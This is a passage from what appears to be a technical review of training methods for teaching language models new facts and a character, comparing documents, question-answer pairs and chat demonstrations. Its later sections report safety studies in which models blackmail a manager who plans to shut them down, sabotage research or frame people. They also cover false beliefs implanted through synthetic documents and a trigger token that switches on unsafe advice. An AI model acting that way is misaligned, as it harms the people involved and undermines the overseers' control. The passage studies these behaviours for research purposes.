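Jiang and colleagues also trained models on questions and articles about other subjects, including economics and politics, before the new film articles. A firm may face a similar case if it has many questions about one product line and none about another. The 7B model scored 36.9% and the 70B model 55.2%, compared with 23.6% and 42.8% when the same material was in the standard order. Training first on other subjects was less effective than training first on films, but even the 7B model scored higher this way than after standard training on film questions.

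The researchers also trained a 7B model on Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic biographies after training it on these other subjects. It correctly answered 58.1% of questions about the people in the biographies, compared with 29.6% for a model trained only on the biographies.

A more realistic test used 93 questions that people had asked on Google about the new films. Pre-instruction-tuning scored 29.0% and the standard order 21.5%, a difference of seven questions. The result suggests that the benefit extends beyond questions in the style of the generated ones, but the sample is too small to measure the benefit well.

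All the practice material consisted of short encyclopedia passages with generated questions. The passages varied in subject but hardly in style, so the tests are weaker evidence about whether practice on film articles would help with a pump manual. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found almost no transfer from practice on biographies to tests on films. Pre-instruction-tuning scored 4.5%, against 3.8% for the standard order.

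### Pretrained models and models trained from scratch

Allen-Zhu and Li's models almost completely failed when questions followed single-version biographies. But Llama 2 7B could answer more than a quarter of the film questions before any question phase, and slightly more after one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 had already had practice during pretraining, because the data included ordinary documents and question-answer pairs. A model trained from scratch has to learn what a question is from the experiment's data.

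Zhu and colleagues found the same difference on biographies. After training on one biography per person and no questions, Llama 2 7B gave exactly the right answer to 52.0% of questions when the prompt included one example question.

Some kinds of documents remain hard to learn from even after pretraining. Zhu and colleagues also rebuilt the film dataset, because the original was not public. After training on documents and then questions, Llama 2 7B scored 91.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers on the biographies, and 46.9 on the films. The biographies state one fact per sentence in a fixed template, while the film articles combine many facts in longer passages. For a pretrained model, the standard order may be adequate for simple text but much less so for dense prose.

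### Later comparisons on other models

Zhang, Peng and colleagues ran the broadest later comparison, using biographies that appeared on Wikipedia after the models' pretraining. In their version of pre-instruction-tuning, the models trained on each old biography directly after the questions about it, and then on the new biographies. The scores are again percentages of exact answers.

| Model | Documents, then questions | Pre-instruction-tuning |
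|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.9 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 8.6 | 5.9 |

Pre-instruction-tuning did clearly better on three of the six models and slightly better on the chat model. It made no difference on Qwen2 and did worse on Gemma. On a separate collection of news articles, it raised Llama 2 7B's score from 13.4% to 19.0%.

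The low scores partly reflect light training. Zhang and colleagues made only three passes over the new biographies, at a sixth of the learning rate that Jiang and colleagues used for documents. Llama 2 7B reached a perplexity of 6.8 under the standard order and 2.1 under pre-instruction-tuning, so the comparison partly measures how quickly each method memorised the text. Gemma's perplexity was still 4.2 after pre-instruction-tuning, which makes its poor result hard to interpret. Qwen2's had fallen to 2.0, so insufficient memorisation is a less convincing explanation for why it did not improve.

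In the same experiments, mixing the old questions with the old and new biographies in one run scored 20.7% on Llama 2 7B, while pre-instruction-tuning scored 11.6%, or 20.1% with a questions-only warm-up. This reverses the ranking from the original film experiments, where the mixture was 6 points behind pre-instruction-tuning. A developer who has all the documents therefore can't assume that separate phases will beat one mixed run.

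Practice on one kind of question doesn't guarantee that a model can use the same facts in another format. On a test that asked whether a statement about a person was true, false or impossible to judge, Llama 2 7B scored 11.9% after pre-instruction-tuning and 39.1% after the standard order. Choosing at random among the three options would score about 33%, so the pre-instruction-tuned model was probably failing to answer in the required form. Adding the warm-up raised its score to 42.3%.

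*Self-Tuning* extends pre-instruction-tuning with exercises generated automatically from the old documents, including summaries, true-or-false statements and fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model then trains on the new documents together with the old questions, and finally on the new documents alone. Llama 2 7B reached 31.5% and Gemma 36.8%, even though Gemma had gained nothing from ordinary pre-instruction-tuning. Leaving the old questions out of the middle phase lowered the Llama score to 23.7%. Varied exercises and continued review of old questions therefore seem more reliable than one early block of questions.

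### Models that already have instruction tuning

A model that already answers questions well might gain less from practising on them first. The Llama 2 results fit this, as pre-instruction-tuning added 6.5 points to the base model but only 2.6 to the chat version. Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the more recent Qwen2.5-1.5B, which, even without the broader first stage, answered 60.3% of the list items that Pythia-410M always missed. They expect the benefit to depend on a model's size, pretraining and instruction tuning.

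*Intern-S1* (2025), which describes a scientific model, compares base and instruction-tuned models as starting points for document training. It reports similar results from both in one set of experiments, but better results from the instruction-tuned model where post-training had added substantial new abilities.

*StatLLaMA* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion for a model specialised in statistics: starting with a model that could already follow instructions worked considerably better than adding general instruction tuning between the documents and the specialised fine-tuning. Adding that tuning raised the score on school mathematics problems after the specialised fine-tuning from 33.9% to 36.5%, but left the score on an advanced statistics exam unchanged. Later reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the mathematics score to 27.0%. Both studies are consistent with putting instruction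 practice early, but they measure general or specialised skill, not recall of facts that appear only in the new documents.

Questions or exercises during document training still help when the starting model is already instruction-tuned. *IKnow* (2025) compared plain next-token training with instruction-style exercises on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 1.7B. The exercises did better in 19 of 24 comparisons. In one case, plain training that updated all the weights reduced Llama's score on a question-answering test from 34.7 to 0.2, while plain training with LoRA raised it to 37.2. More elaborate exercises, designed to teach the content of the documents, helped Llama but did not consistently help Qwen3.

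General instruction data may also replace some of the questions about old documents. In *Mix-CPT* (2024), Jiang, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on new material mixed with about 326,000 general instruction examples and 64,000 preferred responses from another dataset. They then fine-tuned it briefly on examples already used in training. They report better results than with the standard order on both specialised and general tasks, although they wrote no questions about the specialised documents. They also added a loss term that keeps the model close to its original predictions, so the improvement can't be credited to the instruction data alone.

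## Choosing documents, question-answer pairs or chat as the carrier of new content

A developer has to decide whether to turn new material into questions before deciding when to train on those questions. Pre-instruction-tuning leaves new documents as prose and relies on training with questions about old ones. A developer could instead convert the new documents into question-answer pairs, append questions to each document, or train on several forms at once.

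Suppose a pump manual contains this passage:

> The Marlow 3 stops when its inlet pressure falls below 0.4 bar, because running dry damages the seal. To restart it, open the inlet valve, wait for the pressure to recover, then press reset.

| Form | What the model trains on | Tokens that usually carry the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The passage itself, or a retelling such as a technician's blog post | All |
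| Prose with tasks attached | The passage, then "Why does it stop?" and "Running dry damages the seal" | All |
| Question-answer pair | "At what inlet pressure does the Marlow 3 stop?" and "Below 0.4 bar" | The answer |
| Extracted fact as an instruction pair | "Tell me a fact about the Marlow 3" and "The Marlow 3 stops when its inlet pressure falls below 0.4 bar" | The response |
| Document as chat | A user's question about how the Marlow 3 protects itself, and a reply that gives nearly the whole passage | The reply |

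The attached question makes sense only next to the passage. The model can find the answer in the text just above it, so the question trains reading more than recall. The separate question names the pump, so the model has to answer from its weights.

### Turning documents into instruction pairs

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Instruct*, converted everything and trained on no documents at all. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, does most of the work, in six steps:

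1. It lists every entity in a document, such as a person, company or product, then checks for any it missed.
2. For each entity, it lists the facts that the document states, and again checks for omissions.
3. It rewrites facts that are unclear on their own, so that each one names its subject.
4. It removes duplicates.
5. It paraphrases each remaining fact, five times in the main test of this step.
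6. A simple program pairs each paraphrase with one of 25 requests, such as "Tell me a fact about" the entity.

One of the documents describes an invented company, QuantumQuirkySprouts Labs. The facts extracted from it include that Mia Hawthorne is the company's Chief Innovation Officer. In training, the model states this fact in response to a general request for a fact about her. In the test, it has to say what position she holds, a question it was not trained on.

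Conversion can lose information, so the researchers tested how well GPT-4o could answer questions with only the extracted facts in its prompt. It scored 95.5% on the invented companies, compared with 98.4% with the original documents.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three collections: documents about 23 invented companies, Wikipedia pages on obscure subjects, and news articles with questions that require combining information from several articles. A language model judged the answers, and only fully correct ones counted.

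| Training material | Invented companies | Obscure Wikipedia facts | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 13.2 | 22.4 |
| Original documents | 4.2 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| 100 rewordings of each document | 17.7 | 49.2 | 41.2 |
| Generated essays on how entities relate | 53.5 | 73.4 | 50.6 |
| Instruction pairs | 81.8 | 76.8 | 56.5 |

Instruction pairs scored highest in every comparison, but their lead over the essays ranged from 28 points on the companies to 3 on Wikipedia. The choice of prose mattered even more, with the essays beating the original documents by 49 points on the companies.

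The comparison also changes several things at once. Ovadia and colleagues mixed the instruction pairs with general chat data in one stage, whereas the models trained on prose had a separate round of instruction tuning afterwards. The essay-trained model answered fewer company questions after that round than before it. The instruction pairs also consist of short statements that name their subject, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that models recall facts easily from statements of this form. No model was trained on the same statements as plain text, so the chat format itself may have contributed little to the result.

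The single stage did preserve other abilities better. On school mathematics problems, the original model scored 77.6%. After training on the news collection, it scored 75.7% with instruction pairs and between 65.5% and 69.6% with the three kinds of prose. Instruction pairs also raised the model's score when the right articles were in the prompt, from 70.7% to 80.0%, while every kind of prose lowered it.

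A developer can also change how the model trains on prose without converting it. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts the input text during next-token training and reports that, in tests on the same invented companies, this works alongside rewording.

### Attaching tasks to the original text

Appending questions to a document keeps its full text, so the training data doesn't depend on how well a model extracts the facts. Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, did this with simple text patterns. For example, when "Therefore" joins two sentences, a program can ask for the effect of the first and use the second as the answer. Other patterns produce requests for a title, a definition or a sentence containing certain technical terms. The patterns added about two tasks per text on average.

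LLaMA 7B was trained on biomedical abstracts, financial news or court opinions, then tested on tasks from the same field. The scores are averages across tasks.

| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Text with tasks | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
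| Text with tasks and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

The attached tasks helped in all three fields, but general instructions with no text from the field did even better in finance and law. Much of the gain therefore comes from preserving the model's ability to respond to prompts. The model trained on raw text had still learned something from it, because it scored higher than the original model once both had been fine-tuned on the test tasks.

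Patterns find only the few kinds of question that a document's wording signals. *Improving Domain Adaptation through Extended-Text Reading Comprehension* (2024) used ChatGPT to write the questions instead, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write similar ones cheaply for a large corpus.

Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Pre-Training*, also trained a model to write the tasks, about five for each text. They joined several texts and their tasks into one long example and computed the loss on every token. With equal numbers of training tokens, Llama 3 8B scored 61.3 in biomedicine and 74.7 in finance when trained this way, compared with 58.4 and 72.0 when trained on raw text. Both training mixtures included general instructions.

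Other runs in the study make it doubtful that the model learned more facts this way. A model trained on general instructions alone, with none of the field's texts, scored 58.6 and 73.3, slightly more than one trained on the mixture with raw text. When each example contained only one text and its tasks, the scores were 58.5 and 73.1, so the advantage depended on joining several texts and their tasks in one example. Such joined examples resemble a prompt with worked examples, which suggests that the model was learning to use such prompts.

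More recent work leaves out the document and trains only on question-answer pairs. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, turned about 18 million real user queries into templates and filled them in from pretraining documents. At least 80% of each answer is copied from the source, so the model still trains on much of the original text. They trained models of 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on equal numbers of tokens. On a mixture of academic tests, models trained on these pairs scored 31.7%, compared with 19.8% for the data from *Instruction Pre-Training* and 17.8% for raw text.

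The comparison with raw text is biased towards the pairs, because only they trained the model on the instruction format used in the tests. The gap between the two kinds of instruction data is more informative. Patel and colleagues attribute it to more varied, realistic queries, but their questions also make sense without the source document. They didn't test either difference separately, so the result doesn't show how much self-contained wording matters. *EVE* (2026), which describes a model for Earth observation, takes a similar approach. It rewrites questions about a passage so that they stand alone and uses them alongside generated study documents.

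### Prose and questions at equal size

A fair comparison between forms needs equal amounts of good material in each. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* generated about four billion words per method and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. In the paper's own method, the model comes up with ways to study each document, such as building a timeline or linking a fact to related ones, and applies them to write new text.

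| Training material | Obscure Wikipedia facts | Facts from financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated originals | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Varied study texts | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Paraphrases, pairs and study texts tailored to the test | 66.7 | 64.5 |

Questions worked far better than paraphrases on Wikipedia but about equally well on the filings. They worked well in small amounts, but generating more of them improved results little. Results with the study texts kept improving as the researchers generated more. Since those texts can include questions if the model chooses that strategy, this result supports variety more than prose.

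In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found smaller differences between forms on 200 Wikipedia passages. After training on 120 million tokens of generated text, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.9% with rewordings, 89.6% with question-answer pairs and 91.3% with a mixture of seven forms, including case studies, discussions and teacher-style explanations. With the passage in the prompt, it scored 91.4%. Almost any reasonable form works at this scale, where the generated text is about 4,000 times as long as the original passages.

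With a smaller budget of 22 million tokens, each of the seven forms scored between 79.0% and 85.5% alone, and all seven together scored 87.7%. Two of them combined, inferred consequences and in-depth questions, scored 88.2%. Adding or removing other forms changed the score by two or three points with no clear pattern, so there is little reason to search for the perfect set.

Prose may work better than question-answer pairs when the source documents are long. On articles and stories of about 5,000 tokens each, models trained on essays about the relations between entities scored 56.2%, while those trained on question-answer pairs scored 52.3%. But GPT-4-Turbo wrote the essays and a weaker model wrote the questions, so the writing model's ability could explain much of the gap. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions instead, the score was 53.0% with only 6% as many tokens.

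*DKL* makes a different argument for keeping documents, which is that no set of questions is certain to cover everything in them. Its researchers trained on complete documents and added questions amounting to half as many words, with the loss on the question as well as the answer. To protect the chat model's abilities, they trained the corresponding base model and transferred the change in its weights:

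$$\theta^* = \theta_I + \alpha\,\Delta\theta_B$$

Here $\theta_I$ is the chat model's weights, $\Delta\theta_B$ is the change that training made to the base model, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor of at most 1. On a technical manual about data storage, they tested questions for which a search tool had failed to supply the right passages. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 79.3%, higher than with two methods that trained on questions alone and needed several times as much generated text.

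### The same constitution as documents and as chat

Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats on a different kind of content: Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals. They had Claude write several collections of documents about the constitution, in different styles. They also made a chat version of each collection, in which a user asks a suitable question and the assistant replies with a lightly reworded document.

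Every document collection outperformed every chat version on factual recall of the constitution and on a test for hallucination (made-up claims). On open-ended questions about values and beliefs, the documents were only slightly better. The most effective documents resembled ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report.

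This is a cleaner test of format than *Knowledge-Instruct*, because the two versions had nearly the same content. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand the result, but they hypothesize that a model learns most of what it knows from documents in pretraining and later learns from chat how to use that knowledge. If so, a chat in which the assistant describes Claude's values might teach the model that the description is true, or that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about this topic.

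An experiment they cite as agreeing with theirs suggests a further cause. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F. They generated both documents and chats that supported each claim. Chats were less effective than documents when the loss covered only the assistant's reply, as is standard, but equally effective when the loss also covered the user's message.

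The assistant makes the same false statements in both versions of the chats. If those statements alone taught a habit of fabrication, both versions should have done worse than documents, so the choice of loss must matter too. Anthropic's explanation could still be partly right if a model treats a transcript as a document about the world when it predicts all of it, and as instructions for playing a part when it predicts only the replies. Nobody has tested this directly. If the chat versions of the constitution used the standard loss, an easy test would be to include the user's messages in the loss.

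The success of *Knowledge-Instruct* doesn't refute the explanation either. A model with a habit of saying that Mia Hawthorne is Chief Innovation Officer gives the right answer when asked, whether or not it has learned that this is true. The habit would do harm on questions the training didn't cover. The company tests contain only questions that the documents answer, so they give no credit for saying "I don't know". A better test would include questions the passage doesn't answer, such as the Marlow 3's weight, and count how often the model invents an answer.

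Other differences may also explain why the results point in opposite directions:

- *Knowledge-Instruct* split documents into single facts and paraphrased them, while the chat versions of the constitution kept each document almost whole. Only the first method gave the model extra practice on each fact.
- Its weakest competitors were raw documents and close rewordings. Anthropic compared chat with large, varied collections of generated documents.
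- It started from a model that already had instruction tuning, which plain document training can damage. Anthropic's document training generally started from a base model, with chat training afterwards.
- A company's address is the same whoever states it. A reply about the assistant's own values is both a claim and an example of how the assistant talks, so the model could learn the wording without the fact.

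Results also depend on how knowledge is tested. Slocum and colleagues compared rewordings of a single description with documents of many types, using 40,000 texts in each case. Variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but a large one when the model had to apply it, for instance by estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A model trained on converted facts may therefore recall them well but apply them poorly, although *Knowledge-Instruct* kept a small lead on questions that combine several news articles.

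### Matching the form to the content

For isolated facts, such as a pump's pressure limit, developers should use short statements that name their subject, in several wordings, together with self-contained questions. They should also keep the source documents or varied retellings in the mixture to cover what the questions miss. The evidence for using several forms is fairly strong because it comes from different teams, models and collections. The evidence that questions work better than good prose is weaker, and their advantage shrinks when there is plenty of generated text.

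Procedures should stay in prose, with the steps together and in order, along with questions about when and why to take them. Splitting the restart instructions into separate facts could preserve every step but lose the order. This advice is mostly inference. The *DKL* result on a technical manual supports combining documents with questions, but none of these studies tested whether a model could carry out a procedure it had learned. Where mistakes would be serious, the manual should also be in the prompt. On the full set of questions about financial filings, many of which require reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44% with the relevant documents in its prompt and at most 27% from memory.

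Varied documents are the better way to teach a model what its character is and why. The evidence is suggestive but not settled, because the only direct comparison comes from one company testing its own models, and the experiments on false claims support it only partially. That comparison also used chat that describes a character. Chat that shows the character acting can be very efficient. Kutasov and colleagues trained on three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas, which cut the rate of harmful actions in their tests from 22% to about 1%. A developer who wants Petrel to admit uncertainty therefore has good reason to write both documents and demonstrations.

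## Training on documents about a character before demonstrations of it

Once Petrel's developers have written both persona documents and demonstrations, they have to decide which to train the model on first. Published recipes for teaching a character almost always start with the documents. The main argument for this order is that demonstrations show what an assistant does but often not why. A model already trained on documents that explain the character's reasons may learn the intended motive from demonstrations that would otherwise fit several motives.

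### One conversation, two motives

In the town hall conversation, Petrel gives a date and warns that it may be wrong. It might do this so that people know how far they can rely on the date, or it might be avoiding blame by attaching a warning to anything that could turn out to be wrong. Both motives produce the same reply, here and in every other demonstration in which Petrel is unsure.

The motives lead to different answers when a user asks at what inlet pressure the Marlow 3 pump stops and Petrel is certain of the figure. An assistant that cares about accuracy gives the figure plainly, while one that wants to avoid blame adds a warning, because a mistake could ruin the pump. Demonstrations that contain only uncertain answers don't show which response Petrel should give here.

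Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, makes the argument more precise. Let $A$ be the accuracy motive, $B$ the blame-avoiding motive and $D$ the demonstrations:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both motives predict the demonstrations equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose blame avoidance starts out three times as likely as accuracy, perhaps because the web is full of defensive disclaimers. After a thousand ambiguous demonstrations, it is still three times as likely. If persona documents first shift the odds to nine to one in favour of accuracy, they remain nine to one after the same demonstrations.

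A demonstration of the pump question could have the same effect. If the plain answer has a probability of 0.9 under the accuracy motive and 0.1 under blame avoidance, that one conversation multiplies the odds of the accuracy motive by nine, from one to three to three to one. A demonstration that favours the wrong motive can shift the odds just as far the other way.

Under Bayes' rule, the final odds are the same whichever evidence comes first, so the rule gives a reason to use documents but no reason to put them first. Training a neural network isn't literally a Bayesian calculation, though, so order can affect the result. The argument for putting documents first also assumes that training strengthens whichever motive is already stronger. Once a model fits the demonstrations through one motive, the loss is low, so further training does little to switch it to another.

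Baines and colleagues call this problem underdetermined training data, and distinguish it from the problem of having demonstrations that cover too few situations. Kutasov and colleagues focus on the second problem. They suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model relies on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In a test that tempts the model to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

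### Documents that settle ambiguous demonstrations

Baines and colleagues tested the argument directly in the dispatcher experiments. They wrote 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, so an assistant following the charter and one maximising profit would make the same choice. Before training on these demonstrations, some models had trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, some on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and some only on general text. After the demonstrations, all the models were tested on cases where the two motives lead to different crews.

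| Model | Charter documents | General text only | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65 | 22 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75 | 43 | 12 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 90 | 37 | 5 |

The scores are the percentage of decisions in which the model picked the charter's crew, at the largest amount of training that all three groups received. The documents had almost no effect on the smallest model and a very large effect on the biggest. This is good evidence that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations, although most figures come from a single training run. About half of the documents also included worked examples of decisions, so the models had been trained on something close to demonstrations in prose. A small share of conflicting demonstrations can also reverse the effect.

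### Model Spec Midtraining

The best-known version of the documents-first approach is Model Spec Midtraining, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2026. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Google DeepMind summarises the work as showing that training on synthetic documents before chat fine-tuning can shape how the model generalises, and that explaining the reasons for a behaviour can help further.

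In one experiment, the demonstrations show an assistant that prefers cream cheese and other cheeses common in America to European ones. One set of documents connects this preference with affordability, and another connects it with support for America. If the documents determine which motive a model learns, the same demonstrations should make a model trained on the first set more likely to favor affordable things in general, and a model trained on the second set more supportive of America.

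Baines and colleagues reproduced the experiment on six models, as closely as the available data and scoring code allowed. They point out that documents praising America could make a model more pro-American even without demonstrations. To show that the documents change what the demonstrations teach, their effect has to be larger when demonstrations follow. If $T$ is the strength of the trait, the test is:

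$$\left(T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{demonstrations}}\right) - \left(T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}}\right) > 0$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents with demonstrations, and the second is their effect without.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
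| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Seven of the twelve results are positive with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, although Gemma's interval for America only barely excludes it. No negative result is statistically significant. But the effects are small and inconsistent. Mistral Nemo has the largest effect for affordability and almost none for America, while Llama has the largest for America and none for affordability. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the America documents produced stronger pro-American sentiment without the cheese demonstrations than with them.

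The dispatcher experiment gives a much larger value on the same test. Before training on the demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air picked the charter's crew in 33% of decisions after charter documents and 16% after general text. Afterwards, the figures were 90% and 37%, so the gap grew from 17 points to 53. The comparison is rough because the researchers couldn't parse many of the earlier answers. Still, it suggests that documents have more influence when they describe the task in the demonstrations than when the model has to generalize from a taste in cheese to views about a country.

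Baines and colleagues also retested Li and colleagues' released models on agentic misalignment, a set of scenarios in which a model using tools can take a harmful action to protect itself or its goals. The demonstrations here were about 10,000 chat examples with written reasoning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 51% |
| Demonstrations only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 3% | 11% |

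The scores are rates of harmful behaviour and are close to the published ones. When Baines and colleagues retrained the Qwen2.5 models themselves, they measured 44% with demonstrations only and 6% with both. Adding documents therefore reduced harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5 by a large and repeatable amount. For Qwen3, the demonstrations had already produced most of the reduction. Without a figure for documents alone, one can't tell whether the documents changed how Qwen2.5 learned from the demonstrations or simply added a separate effect.

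Li and colleagues also compared a spec of bare rules with one that explained the values behind the same rules. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule as an excuse for breaking it. However, Khursheed and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because they were in its constitution, and one derived the other rules from support for America. The three resulting models scored similarly on tests of misalignment and honesty.

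Reasons may still be useful despite this result. It is rather artificial to derive a ban on causing harm from America's lead in AI, and a more natural reason might generalise better. The models did learn the reasons they were given. When the researchers asked them to explain a choice, one cited its constitution and another cited benefits to America. But this learning can't be attributed to the documents alone, because the developers generated the demonstrations with the constitution in the prompt and kept only those whose reasoning was consistent with it.

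Documents can also limit what a model learns from bad demonstrations. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary. They trained the model on documents about AIs that behave unsafely when this token is present and normally when it is absent. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then tested it without the token.

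The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but no such documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Because the token got its meaning only from the documents, this is unusually clear evidence that earlier documents can change what a model learns from later fine-tuning. However, the effect did not appear reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Plainly asking for harmful advice in the training prompts worked better and required no documents.

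### Anthropic's constitutional documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on fictional stories and documents about Anthropic's constitution, then fine-tuned it on a small set of general chat transcripts. In their main test, the model handles a company's email and reads that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers record how often the model blackmails the manager.

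Training on a large collection of constitutional documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a comparison of collections of different sizes, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The smaller collections contained a slightly different mix of documents, so size may not explain the whole trend.

Stories also reduced harmful actions on their own. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with the constitution, followed by general chat transcripts. This model took harmful actions much less often than one with only the chat training, even though none of the stories were about blackmail or similar temptations. The stories were meant to change the model's general expectations about AIs rather than teach the constitution's contents, so the result supports the idea that these expectations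 influence its behaviour.

A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, also narrated what the AI was thinking. Many described ordinary but difficult conversations in which the AI set boundaries, coped with self-criticism or stayed calm. Adding these stories to the constitutional documents reduced blackmail and other harmful actions by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

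The researchers designed the chat stage in these experiments to teach the model to hold a conversation, not to teach it character. The fall from 65% to 19% therefore shows what documents can do when ordinary chat training follows them, but not how much they add to good demonstrations of the character.

### What demonstrations can do alone

The advice conversations are the other half of the comparison. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of demonstrations without any constitutional documents. They measured the average rate of harmful actions in three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

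| Demonstrations | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The assistant resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Same kind of scenario, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million | 3% |
| Same as above, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

To get more ethical reasoning, the developers generated the replies with an extra instruction in the system prompt, then removed that instruction before training. The most successful instruction was for the assistant to be open about its uncertainty and work within established rules. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of 30 million tokens, so the difference came from its explanations.

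That fits the argument about motives. An assistant that keeps working when it could sabotage a rival might have ethical reasons, or might not have noticed the chance. A reply that explains the decision rules out some of these possibilities. Demonstrations with such explanations can therefore show the motive as well as the behaviour, which weakens the claim that documents must come first to supply the motive.

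The advice conversations were also the least similar to the tests. In one, a security engineer at a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why the decision should involve other people at the company, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The model trained on the advice conversations did better on a broad assessment of misaligned behaviour than models trained on scenarios resembling the tests.

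The 1% and 19% figures come from different starting points and different tests, so they don't show that 3 million tokens of advice work better than hundreds of millions of tokens of documents. Kutasov and colleagues report that documents and demonstrations work best together, but their main comparison doesn't isolate what the documents contribute, because it has no model trained on character-related chat without documents. It has four starting models: one trained on general chat only, one on documents and general chat, and two on documents and character-related chat.

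### Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini

McDougall, Conmy and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wanted Gemini 3 Flash to adopt a set of positive traits, which they listed in a short document. They used this list to generate documents (blog posts, emails, forum threads and research papers) about a Gemini with these traits, and chat demonstrations in which the assistant showed them. They tested training on the documents and demonstrations separately and together. When they used both, they trained on the documents first.

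The demonstrations were single exchanges, mostly about difficult advice. All four tests differed from them:

- A simulated therapy client with delusions tries to get the model to confirm them over a long conversation.
- The model works with tools under pressure to perform well, and could succeed by breaking a rule.
- The model has access to emails and faces a conflict with its goals or a threat to its autonomy.
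- Another model spends five turns trying to make it violate a particular trait, and changes tactics as the conversation develops.

Demonstrations improved the results on all four tests, though sometimes only slightly. Documents improved the results on most of the tests, and often added to the benefit of demonstrations. General ability stayed roughly the same. These results are better evidence than Anthropic's comparison that documents and demonstrations complement each other, because they include models trained on demonstrations alone. They also suggest that a developer who can use only one should choose demonstrations.

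Models trained on documents were much better at describing their traits than models trained only on demonstrations. The team tested this by asking open questions, such as which principles a language model should follow, and scoring how well each point in the answer matched the traits document. But the first models trained on documents could list the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. A developer who tested only what Petrel says about honesty could easily stop training too early.

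The team also spent many weeks on the document stage without good results and often saw severe losses of ability. They think these losses eased partly because they switched to a checkpoint from before chat training. The chat demonstrations were fairly dependable by comparison.

### Drafting, criticising and rewriting

Both companies had language models write the training material in stages. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents that imitate ordinary web text as follows:

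1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document.
2. It divides each type into narrower ones, for example a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. This gives several thousand subtypes.
3. With the constitution in its prompt, it drafts several documents of each subtype in one session, which makes them less alike.
4. A new session of Claude reviews each draft against the constitution and rewrites it.

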